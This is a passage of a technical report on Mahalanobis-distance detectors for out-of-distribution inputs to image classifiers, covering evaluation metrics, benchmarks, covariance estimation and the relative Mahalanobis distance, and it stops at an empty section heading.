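# Mahalanobis-distance detection of out-of-distribution inputs: why it accepts distant inputs, and how training can help

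## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what counts as a false positive?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer instead of guessing. The need is clearest where a confident mistake does harm, and *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) gives autonomous driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection as examples. One long-standing family of detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training classes. These detectors require no retraining of the network and often work well, but they sometimes accept images that no person would confuse with the training data, such as a plain black square.

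An image classifier cannot by itself reject an input. Its earlier layers turn an image into a vector of numbers, called features. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. These probabilities cover only the training classes and always add up to one. For example, if a network trained on cats, dogs and birds receives a photograph of a brick wall and produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 94%. If every logit were 3 lower, indicating weaker support for all three classes, "cat" would still get 94%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

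The design assumes that every test input comes from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. An input that breaks it still receives a known label, often with very high confidence, as *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) points out.

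A detector computes a score S(x) for the input x, meant to be higher for familiar inputs, and accepts the input if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. The classifier's label then stands. If the detector rejects the input, the surrounding system can call a person, move to a safe state or give no answer. Choosing τ requires no unfamiliar examples. Kim and Yoon follow the usual practice of setting τ so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out set of familiar images, which means it rejects one familiar image in twenty.

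### Familiar, near and far

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and show the same classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not come from that distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability mass falls in a region where the training distribution has practically none. The definition applies to images paired with their labels, so a car labelled "car" is OOD for a classifier of animals because that pair never occurs in its training data.

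Benchmarks use a simpler rule and count an image as OOD if it shows none of the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also require that no object from those classes appear in the background. Blurred or repainted pictures of a known class are an awkward case. A blurred dog does not look like the training photographs, but it is still a dog, and Zhang and colleagues count it as ID. When they added such images to the ID side of a test on ImageNet-1K (1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), most detectors lost more than 10% of their score against difficult OOD images. Detectors evidently respond to how an image looks as well as to what it shows.

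OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the training data in content and style, and far-OOD if they differ greatly from it. In the standard example, the training data is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 images are near-OOD. They show other things, such as apples and bottles, but both datasets come from the same larger collection of images and look similar. Photographs of house numbers or close-ups of textures are far-OOD because both their subjects and their low-level image statistics differ from those of CIFAR-10.

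Far-OOD images are those that look very different from the training data to a person, but they may not be very different by the network's measure. Zhang and colleagues expect far-OOD images to be easier to detect than near-OOD ones, and their CIFAR-10 results mostly agree. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, however, the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's top probability, separated near-OOD images slightly better than far-OOD ones (80.3% against 77.8% on the AUROC measure explained below).

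### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images through a detector and sets the threshold so that 950 of the ID images pass. At that threshold, 200 of the OOD images also pass.

| | Accepted as ID | Rejected as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ID images | 950 true positives | 50 false negatives |
| 1,000 OOD images | 200 false positives | 800 true negatives |

FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold. Here it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. A detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95% of all inputs, including OOD ones, so its FPR95 would be 95%, and any higher figure is worse than chance.

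AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. The 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images form 1,000,000 such pairs. If the ID image has the higher score in 930,000 of them, the AUROC is 93%. Random scores would give 50%.

FPR95 and AUROC constrain each other only loosely. All 950 accepted ID images score higher than all 800 rejected OOD images, so the detector ranks those 760,000 pairs correctly. It ranks 10,000 pairs incorrectly, because the 50 rejected ID images all score below the 200 accepted OOD images. The remaining 230,000 pairs could be ranked either way. An FPR95 of 20% is therefore compatible with any AUROC from 76% to 99%, and a method can improve one measure while worsening the other.

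Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of rejections that are mistakes does. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images were OOD, the detector above would accept 20 of them and reject 80. It would also reject 495 ordinary images, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

In the table, ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. This is the reverse of everyday usage, where a smoke detector gives a false positive when it sounds without a fire. The equivalent of that false alarm here is a rejected ID image, which is a false negative. The rest of this report uses the table's convention, so a high false-positive rate means that the detector accepts a large share of OOD inputs.

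Not every paper follows this convention. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, but a year later the paper on version 1.5 of the benchmark defined OOD as positive. Read literally, FPR95 then means the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the detector above, that could be 30% instead of 20%, since the threshold has moved. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the score changes sign along with the labels, because it compares the same pairs. Kim and Yoon follow the version 1.5 protocol but still fix their threshold on ID images, so readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name alone which convention a figure uses.

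### What the score can measure

Some scores use only the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability, the usual baseline, is the probability of the top class. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For the brick wall, the energy score is 4.07 with the original logits and 1.07 after the subtraction, while the top probability is 94% in both cases.

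Feature-based scores use values from one step earlier in the network. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score scales all feature vectors to unit length and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, with k = 1,000 in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the subspace that holds most of the training features, and converts this amount into a logit for an extra class alongside the real ones.

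ViM therefore uses both kinds of information. The two groups are not sharply distinct, since the logits are computed from the features. But the last layer of a ten-class network reduces what may be hundreds of features to ten numbers. If the features change in a way that doesn't affect those numbers, every output-based score stays the same, but a feature-based score can still change.

Density-based detectors fit a probability model to ID data and reject inputs that have low probability under it. The model can be fitted to the images themselves, but Salehi and colleagues warn that autoregressive models, which build up an image's probability piece by piece, can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The common alternative is to fit the model to features. The Mahalanobis score is both density-based and distance-based, because it corresponds to one bell-shaped (Gaussian)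 distribution per class, in which density falls with distance from the class mean. Feature-based detection assumes that unfamiliar images land where training features are rare. If the network maps a texture to the region where it maps trucks, even a perfect model of the ID features will accept the texture.

OOD detection methods also differ in whether they change how the network is trained. A post-hoc method adds a score to a trained network without changing its weights. It works with many architectures and takes little compute, though the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores still need a pass over the training data to collect features. A train-time method changes the loss, the architecture or the training data to make OOD inputs easier to detect, so it requires training the network. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods of both kinds. On CIFAR-10, the two strongest train-time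 methods that used no outlier images beat the best post-hoc scores by about two AUROC points on near-OOD data and three on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, the post-hoc methods did better. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the more elaborate training may need larger models or longer runs at that scale.

### The benchmarks and their moving parts

Most of the comparable evidence comes from OpenOOD, a shared codebase with fixed datasets. OpenOOD pairs each training set with several OOD sets and averages the results separately for the near and far groups.

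| Training data | Version | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1 | the other CIFAR set, TinyImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | the other CIFAR set, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1 | no explicit label: Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |
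| ImageNet-1K | 1.5 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST items of clothing, SVHN house numbers and Places365 scenes. TinyImageNet has objects in 200 classes. The iNaturalist subset for ImageNet contains plants, and OpenImage-O contains assorted photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet collection. Version 1.5 also offers ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of the ImageNet test that takes less compute and uses the same OOD sets.

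Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") after finding objects from the training classes in many older OOD sets. They checked each of its 5,879 images by hand and sorted them into 64 classes, and they also supply 17 kinds of synthetic test image. With one vision transformer, a common type of image network, maximum softmax probability had a mean FPR95 of 52% across NINCO, but the results varied widely by class. The method wrongly accepted 7% of the gramophones and all of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers tend to mistake for sea lions, a training class.

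High far-OOD scores for ImageNet in version 1.5 of the benchmark are weak evidence that a detector rejects grossly unfamiliar images. ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues saw no clean way to define distance by content, so they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. A set on which most detectors fail is therefore unlikely to be in the far group, however strange its images look. Version 1.5 also replaced the digits and house numbers of version 1, largely with ordinary photographs.

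For CIFAR the change is smaller, with SVHN replacing FashionMNIST, but it is enough to shift an average over four sets. Later papers can mix up the two versions. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, credits its benchmark description to the 2022 paper but lists SVHN among the far sets, although the CIFAR tests in that paper used FashionMNIST. Outside OpenOOD, test sets vary much more. Zhang and colleagues charted the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They also found that some authors had tuned their methods on the same OOD images they later tested on, which inflates the results. Yang and colleagues note that even papers using the same datasets may prepare the images differently. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when both are labelled "far-OOD". It is much safer to compare figures within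 one paper, for the same network and group of test sets.

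## How does the Mahalanobis detector score an input?

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is (z − μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations between the value z and the class mean μ. With many features, a class can spread more in some directions than in others, so the same distance from the mean may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned this measure into a detector for trained classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

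Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training data:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and keep its feature vector zᵢ.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get the class mean, μₖ = (1/Nₖ) ∑ zᵢ, where the sum covers the Nₖ images of that class.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, written μ⁽ⁱ⁾, and compute one covariance matrix from all N deviations: C = (1/N) ∑ (zᵢ − μ⁽ⁱ⁾)(zᵢ − μ⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ.
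4. Invert C.

For a new input x with feature vector z, the detector computes the distance to every class mean and takes the negative of the smallest:

Dₖ(x) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

S(x) = −minₖ Dₖ(x)

The minus sign makes the score higher for familiar inputs. Dₖ is a squared distance, though most papers on the detector call it the distance.

The matrix C, which all classes share, holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. As Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++*, C is an average of the classes' own covariance matrices, weighted by class size. It therefore describes the spread within classes but not the distances between them.

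A small example has two features and two equally common classes, A with mean (3, 0) and B with mean (−3, 0). The shared covariance is the identity matrix, so within a class each feature has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. The detector's distance is then the squared Euclidean distance. If the classes are Gaussian, 95% of a class's points lie within a distance of about 6 from its mean. The point (0, 0), midway between the classes, has distance 9 from both means. The point (3, 10) has distance 100 from A and 136 from B. With a threshold of 6, the detector rejects both points, the second by a much wider margin.

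### Why a softmax classifier suggests Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues did not choose the Gaussian model only for convenience. Suppose the features of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and shared covariance C, and the class makes up a share πₖ of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given z is proportional to πₖ exp(−Dₖ/2). Expanding the distance gives

Dₖ = zᵀC⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀC⁻¹z + μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ.

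The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves a softmax over logits of the form wₖᵀz + bₖ, with weights wₖ = C⁻¹μₖ and bias bₖ = −½μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ. A network's last layer has this form. Lee and colleagues infer from this that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian within each class.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a linear softmax, but classes that aren't Gaussian can also produce one. The classifier's probabilities depend only on the ratios between the class densities, and many sets of densities have the same ratios. In the two-class example, the logits are 3z₁ − 4.5 for A and −3z₁ − 4.5 for B, so the classifier doesn't use the second feature, z₂. As long as z₂ has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of z₁, it could be Gaussian, have far heavier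 tails or take only two values, and the classifier would be just as correct.

This also shows why a distance can detect outliers that the softmax probabilities don't reveal. At (3, 10) the softmax gives class A a probability above 99.9999%, although the point lies ten standard deviations from the class mean. The term that cancelled, zᵀC⁻¹z, is the one that grows as an input moves away from all the classes at once. Training the classifier therefore does not directly optimize the term that matters most for detection.

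Lee and colleagues tested the model on real features by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This rule matched the softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The result is good evidence that the classes form separate groups around their means, but weak evidence that the groups are Gaussian, because a term common to all the distances cancels when they are compared. Müller and Hein found that the features of several ImageNet networks depart a long way from the model.

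### The 2018 detector and the version in use now

The original detector had two further parts. Before scoring an image, it changed every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raised the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓS(x))

This step is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to fool a classifier. The step raises the scores of OOD images too, but usually by less. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), which applies the detector to medical images, explains that a small change to the input typically alters the distance faster for ID inputs than for OOD ones.

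The other addition was to combine scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues computed a separate score at the end of each block of the network, using that block's own class means and covariance, and took a weighted sum of the scores. They got the weights from a logistic regression trained to tell ID from OOD images. For each pair of datasets, they tuned these weights and ε on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the OOD images came from the same dataset they then tested on. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), a comparison of uncertainty methods, reports that the detector is the only method in its benchmark that needs a validation set with both ID and OOD images.

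Each part's contribution is clear from the results for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from SVHN. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and perturbs the input.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
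| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The plain detector beat the softmax baseline but did much worse than ODIN, accepting almost half of the house numbers. The figure of 3.6% comes from a detector tuned on house numbers. Because suitable OOD images may not exist in practice, Lee and colleagues also tried tuning on adversarially altered ID images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this raised the FPR95 on SVHN from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN's FPR95 under the same restriction was 87.8%.

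A detector tuned on one kind of OOD image may also fail on another. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the full detector on SVHN. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, AUROC was then 58.4% on TinyImageNet and 43.4%, worse than chance, on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Tuning on the matching OOD set had given 98.2% in both cases. The drop depended heavily on the tuning set, since detectors tuned on TinyImageNet or LSUN still scored above 90% on SVHN.

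Later work mostly dropped both additions. Müller and Hein describe a general move to the features just before the logits, and Kim and Yoon still used that version in 2026, with one shared covariance. This version needs no OOD examples, no gradient at test time and no settings apart from the threshold. The headline 2018 results come from a different detector than the one now in use. The closest match in the table to the current version has an FPR95 of 45.5%.

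### Which directions count most

The covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the training deviations are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If aᵢ is the input's displacement from a class mean along that direction, then with d features the distance becomes a plain sum:

D = ∑ aᵢ²/λᵢ, for i = 1 to d

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, interpret each term as a one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the training features have variance 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A displacement of 1 in the first direction adds 0.01 to the distance, while the same displacement in the second adds 100. The Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the second direction 10,000 times as much weight, whereas Euclidean distance weights both equally.

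Kamoi and Kobayashi argued that these thin directions explain why the detector works well on ordinary networks with hundreds of features, even though one shared covariance describes the classes poorly. The fit is poor because a softmax layer compares features with class weights mainly by angle, so classes tend to spread outwards from the origin like spokes, each long in a different direction. In a network with only two final features, trained on handwritten digits, the fitted ellipses visibly missed the classes.

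To find out why, Kamoi and Kobayashi took a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 final features and split its feature directions by variance. The nine directions with the most variance classified test images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. They call the choice of nine arbitrary, but it is a natural cutoff because ten class means can differ in at most nine independent directions. The 503 low-variance directions were more useful for detecting SVHN images. Using them alone gave an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 93.92% for the full distance. Using only the nine high-variance directions gave 88.09%, slightly below the 89.33% of plain Euclidean distance.

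The two splits differ slightly because the class-based distance subtracts the class means before finding the directions and the classification test did not. Kamoi and Kobayashi removed this doubt by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes. This marginal Mahalanobis distance also reached 93.92%, or 93.94% with the same 503 directions that had classified poorly. With perturbation and several layers added, the marginal version came within 0.8 points of the original in all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set when the tuning and test images came from the same OOD set.

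Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the detector mostly uses information that the classifier does not, contrary to the reasoning that motivated the detector. If so, it should combine well with ODIN, which uses the classifier's output, and it did in most of their tests. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with tuning on SVHN and testing on TinyImageNet, adding ODIN to the marginal distance raised AUROC from 89.4% to 96.4%.

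This explains why the detector can work even if the Gaussian model is wrong. But it also makes the detector's success look somewhat accidental, because ordinary classifier training doesn't force unfamiliar images to deviate along the thin directions. The direct evidence that they do comes from one network and one far-OOD dataset. In a near-OOD test, Ren and colleagues found the separation in the wide directions instead, which led them to propose the relative Mahalanobis distance.

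### What changes in a thousand dimensions

The limit of 6 in the two-class example applies only to two features. With d features, the distance from the mean of a Gaussian class is a sum of d independent squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Müller and Hein study a SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features. If those features were Gaussian, ID distances would have a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45, and the 95% limit would be 1,024 + 1.645 × 45, or about 1,098.

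Almost all ID inputs would then lie in a thin shell around their class mean, at distances of roughly 930 to 1,115. Hardly any would lie close to the mean, even though the density is highest there, because very little of a high-dimensional space is close to any one point.

With many features, the detector can miss a large deviation in a single direction. Suppose an input is typical in 1,023 directions but lies 8 standard deviations out in the last. If that last direction were the only feature, the deviation would clearly mark the input as outside the class. Here it adds only 64 to the distance, bringing the expected total to 1,087, and the detector accepts about 60% of such inputs.

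The test is also one-sided, rejecting distances that are too large but never those that are too small. An input at a class mean has distance 0 and gets the best possible score, although its distance is more than 22 standard deviations below the ID average. This hardly matters in two dimensions, where many ordinary points lie near the mean, but in 1,024 dimensions an input at the mean is as unusual as one far outside the shell.

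Small deviations in many directions can offset a very large one in another. If an input deviates half as much as usual in 1,023 directions, those directions contribute about 256 to the total instead of 1,023. The input could then lie 25 standard deviations out in the remaining direction, which adds 625, and still pass easily with a total of 881. Real inputs can also pass because the detector has no lower limit on distance. Müller and Hein found that images with small feature vectors, including some plain black ones, tend to get small distances and pass as ID.

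### Estimating the covariance from limited data

In practice the detector has to estimate the covariance matrix C, a symmetric matrix with 524,800 separate entries for 1,024 features. With fewer training images than features, C has no inverse, because the training features do not vary in some directions. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on a rival detector, notes that C often lacks full rank and that a pseudo-inverse then replaces the inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives these directions zero weight, so an input can move any distance along them without changing its score. Yet a deviation in a direction where the training features do not vary ought to be strong evidence that the input is OOD. ViM's measure of what lies outside the main feature subspace targets this kind of evidence.

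Even when there are enough images to invert the estimated covariance, the inverse can be inaccurate. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) show in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the largest eigenvalues of an estimated covariance tend to be too large and the smallest too small. The distance divides by these eigenvalues, so a variance estimated at a tenth of its true value makes its term ten times too large. The directions with the least variance, which mattered most in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, are most prone to this error.

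Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect in simulations by drawing training and test points from the same Gaussian and fitting a mean and covariance to the training points. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, the test points were clearly further from the fitted mean than the training points were. The size of the gap agrees with theory, in which the average distance is exactly 2,000 for training points and the expected distance is about 3,300 for new points. A threshold set on training images would therefore reject nearly all new images from the same distribution, so the threshold has to be set on held-out images.

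That raises the threshold, so the detector misses moderately unfamiliar inputs. Maciejewski and colleagues take the square root of the distance, which would average about 45 if the covariance were known perfectly. They concluded that OOD points become recognisable only beyond 62 with 5,000 training points, and beyond 50 with 20,000. In another simulation with 2,000 features, they moved the OOD points by 8 standard deviations. With 1,000 training points in each of two classes and a shared covariance, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, while a method based on the local density of neighbouring points stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score did almost as well as the density method.

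Detectors share one covariance among all classes largely to reduce this problem. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 50,000 in total, so by the same theory, pooling would reduce the excess distance of new points from about 67% to about 4%. For ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million images and 1,024 features, the excess after pooling would be around 0.1%. Maciejewski and colleagues found a similar reduction in real features. On CIFAR-10, their statistic for the gap between training and test distances averaged 40.1 with a separate covariance per class and 8.8 with a shared one, which is about the same as for Euclidean distance.

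But a more stable estimate did not make a better detector. The table gives their AUROC figures for four versions of the distance. The diagonal version keeps each feature's variance and omits the covariances.

| Training data and OOD set | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
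| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The shared covariance was never the best of the four and was the worst in both near-OOD tests. But Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance worked clearly better than Euclidean distance, so the ranking evidently depends on the network and the data. Estimation error is probably not the main reason for the poor near-OOD results, because on CIFAR-10 the shared version had almost no more estimation error than Euclidean distance.

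Where estimation error does matter, the standard remedy is shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf replace the estimated covariance with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C* = (1 − ρ)C + ρmI

Here m is the average eigenvalue of C, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries divided by the number of features. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. Its ideal value is the expected squared error of C divided by the expected squared difference between C and mI, so a less accurate estimate gets more shrinkage. The true error is unknown, but Ledoit and Wolf derived a way to estimate ρ from the data. In an example from the Python library scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.covariance.ledoit_wolf*, 50 points with two features give ρ = 0.23.

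Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors and pulls each eigenvalue towards the average, m, so that λᵢ becomes (1 − ρ)λᵢ + ρm. If m is 1 and ρ is 0.1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 becomes 0.109, and the weight of that direction in the distance falls from 100 to about 9. This helps if the eigenvalue was small because of sampling error, but if the direction really has so little variance, shrinkage discards some of the sensitivity that Kamoi and Kobayashi credited for the detector's success. Using one ρ for all directions is also crude. According to *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), it captures most of the possible improvement when features are numerous relative to samples or the true eigenvalues are close together. The eigenvalues of network features are often far apart. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, nine of the 512 directions held about 70% of the variance.

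## What does the relative Mahalanobis distance change, and what does it give up?

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is the Mahalanobis distance (MD) from an input to a class minus the input's distance to the training data as a whole. Ren and colleagues proposed it because MD often fails on near-OOD inputs. Like MD, it requires no retraining and no OOD examples. The subtraction removes a lot of noise, but it also removes every deviation in directions along which the training classes do not differ, so RMD can miss an input that is unusual only in those directions.

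### Noise from uninformative directions

Ren and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and split MD into its terms aᵢ²/λᵢ. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images had clearly larger terms on average than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, the two averages were about the same.

The remaining directions still count towards the total, and the ordinary variation between images, added up over hundreds of them, can hide a real difference in the top 120. The AUROC was only about 75%.

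An obvious remedy is to drop the unhelpful directions, and Ren and colleagues tried every possible cutoff. Keeping the top 76 directions gave the best AUROC, 79.7%, but finding that cutoff required OOD images. Performance fell when they discarded directions from the top instead. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite on images of house numbers, where the low-variance directions alone did as well as all the directions together. The two studies used different networks and training sets, but which directions are useful evidently also depends on the OOD inputs.

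### The formula as a likelihood ratio

RMD needs one more Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without regard to class. Its mean μ₀ is the average of all N feature vectors, and its covariance is C₀ = (1/N) ∑ (zᵢ − μ₀)(zᵢ − μ₀)ᵀ. The score is then

D₀(x) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

RMDₖ(x) = Dₖ(x) − D₀(x)

S(x) = −minₖ RMDₖ(x)

A low RMD means the input is familiar. D₀ is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which Kamoi and Kobayashi tested as a detector on its own. It is the same for every class, so subtracting it never changes which class is nearest. Over the training data, the distance to an input's own class and D₀ both average d, the number of features, so their difference averages zero whatever the value of d.

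The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the distance, minus half the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, plus a constant. If pₖ is the density of class k and p₀ that of the background Gaussian, then

log pₖ(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMDₖ(x) + ½ log(|C₀|/|C|).

The last term is the same for all inputs and classes, so RMD ranks inputs by how much better their features fit the best-fitting class than the background. An input can be very improbable under every class and still get a good score if it is at least as improbable under the background.

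The idea came from earlier work on generative models, in which a ratio between two models cancelled image content unrelated to the classes. It doesn't require Gaussians. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of density model, the ratio raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.1% to 78.3%. Both the gain and the final AUROC were lower than with Gaussians.

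### Where RMD helped

The table gives selected AUROC results from Ren and colleagues. The genomics test uses DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. CLINC tests whether a text classifier can detect user requests outside its known intents. ViT is an image transformer, and BERT is a language model.

| Network | Training data and OOD set | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% |
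| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| Convolutional network, from scratch | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% |

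For the networks trained from scratch, RMD mostly made up for a weakness of MD, since it beat the simplest baseline by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. That baseline, maximum softmax probability, needs no fitting and scored 80.14%, 89.27% and 66.53% on the same three tests.

Fine-tuning on the ID data removed most of RMD's advantage. MD beat RMD in three of the six fine-tuned tests, by at most 1.4 points. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling classes apart, which would leave RMD little noise to remove. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation, from a larger comparison of pretrained image models. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, RMD beat MD in most settings, and it gained most on models not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

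RMD was also more stable during training. After 50,000 training steps, the genomics network had a test accuracy of 82.2%, and MD had an AUROC of 66.2%. By step 500,000, accuracy had risen to 85.7%, but MD's AUROC had dropped to 53.1%. RMD improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off. Part of the large genomics gap in the table therefore depends on when training stopped. For BERT, MD's early peak of 77.5% was higher than RMD's final 72.0%, but finding that peak requires OOD examples, and the classifier was still poorly trained then.

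### Which deviations cancel

The cost of the subtraction follows from the definition by a short calculation. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means:

C₀ = C + B, where B = ∑ πₖ (μₖ − μ₀)(μₖ − μ₀)ᵀ

πₖ is again the share of the data in class k. The means of K classes can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions, and B contributes nothing in all other directions.

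Now rescale the features so that C becomes the identity matrix, and rotate the axes so that B becomes diagonal. Let vᵢ be the variance of the class means along axis i. Let uᵢ and mₖᵢ be the positions of the input and of class k's mean along that axis, measured from the overall mean. Then

RMDₖ(x) = ∑ [(uᵢ − mₖᵢ)² − uᵢ²/(1 + vᵢ)].

If the class means coincide along an axis, vᵢ and every mₖᵢ are zero, and the term becomes uᵢ² − uᵢ² = 0, however large uᵢ is. This is exact even if the features aren't Gaussian, as long as C is invertible and both covariances come from the same training data.

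Along the other axes the loss is partial. The squared position uᵢ² has weight 1 in MD and weight vᵢ/(1 + vᵢ) in RMD, which is the share of the variance along that axis due to differences between classes. An axis keeps 90% of its weight if the variance of the class means along it is nine times the variance within a class, and 9% if it is a tenth of the variance within a class.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, RMD therefore depends on at most nine directions and ignores at least 503. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and 768 features, the class means can differ in every direction, so RMD doesn't have to ignore any direction completely. RMD should lose the most information in networks with few classes and many features.

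The remaining directions are those of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) notes that projecting onto this small subspace loses no information for classification when there are more features than classes. RMD keeps only the information that the Gaussian classifier needs to choose among the known classes, and could be computed from the differences between that classifier's logits. The term zᵀC⁻¹z, which gave MD its advantage over the softmax, cancels except along the directions that separate the classes.

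### The two-class example again

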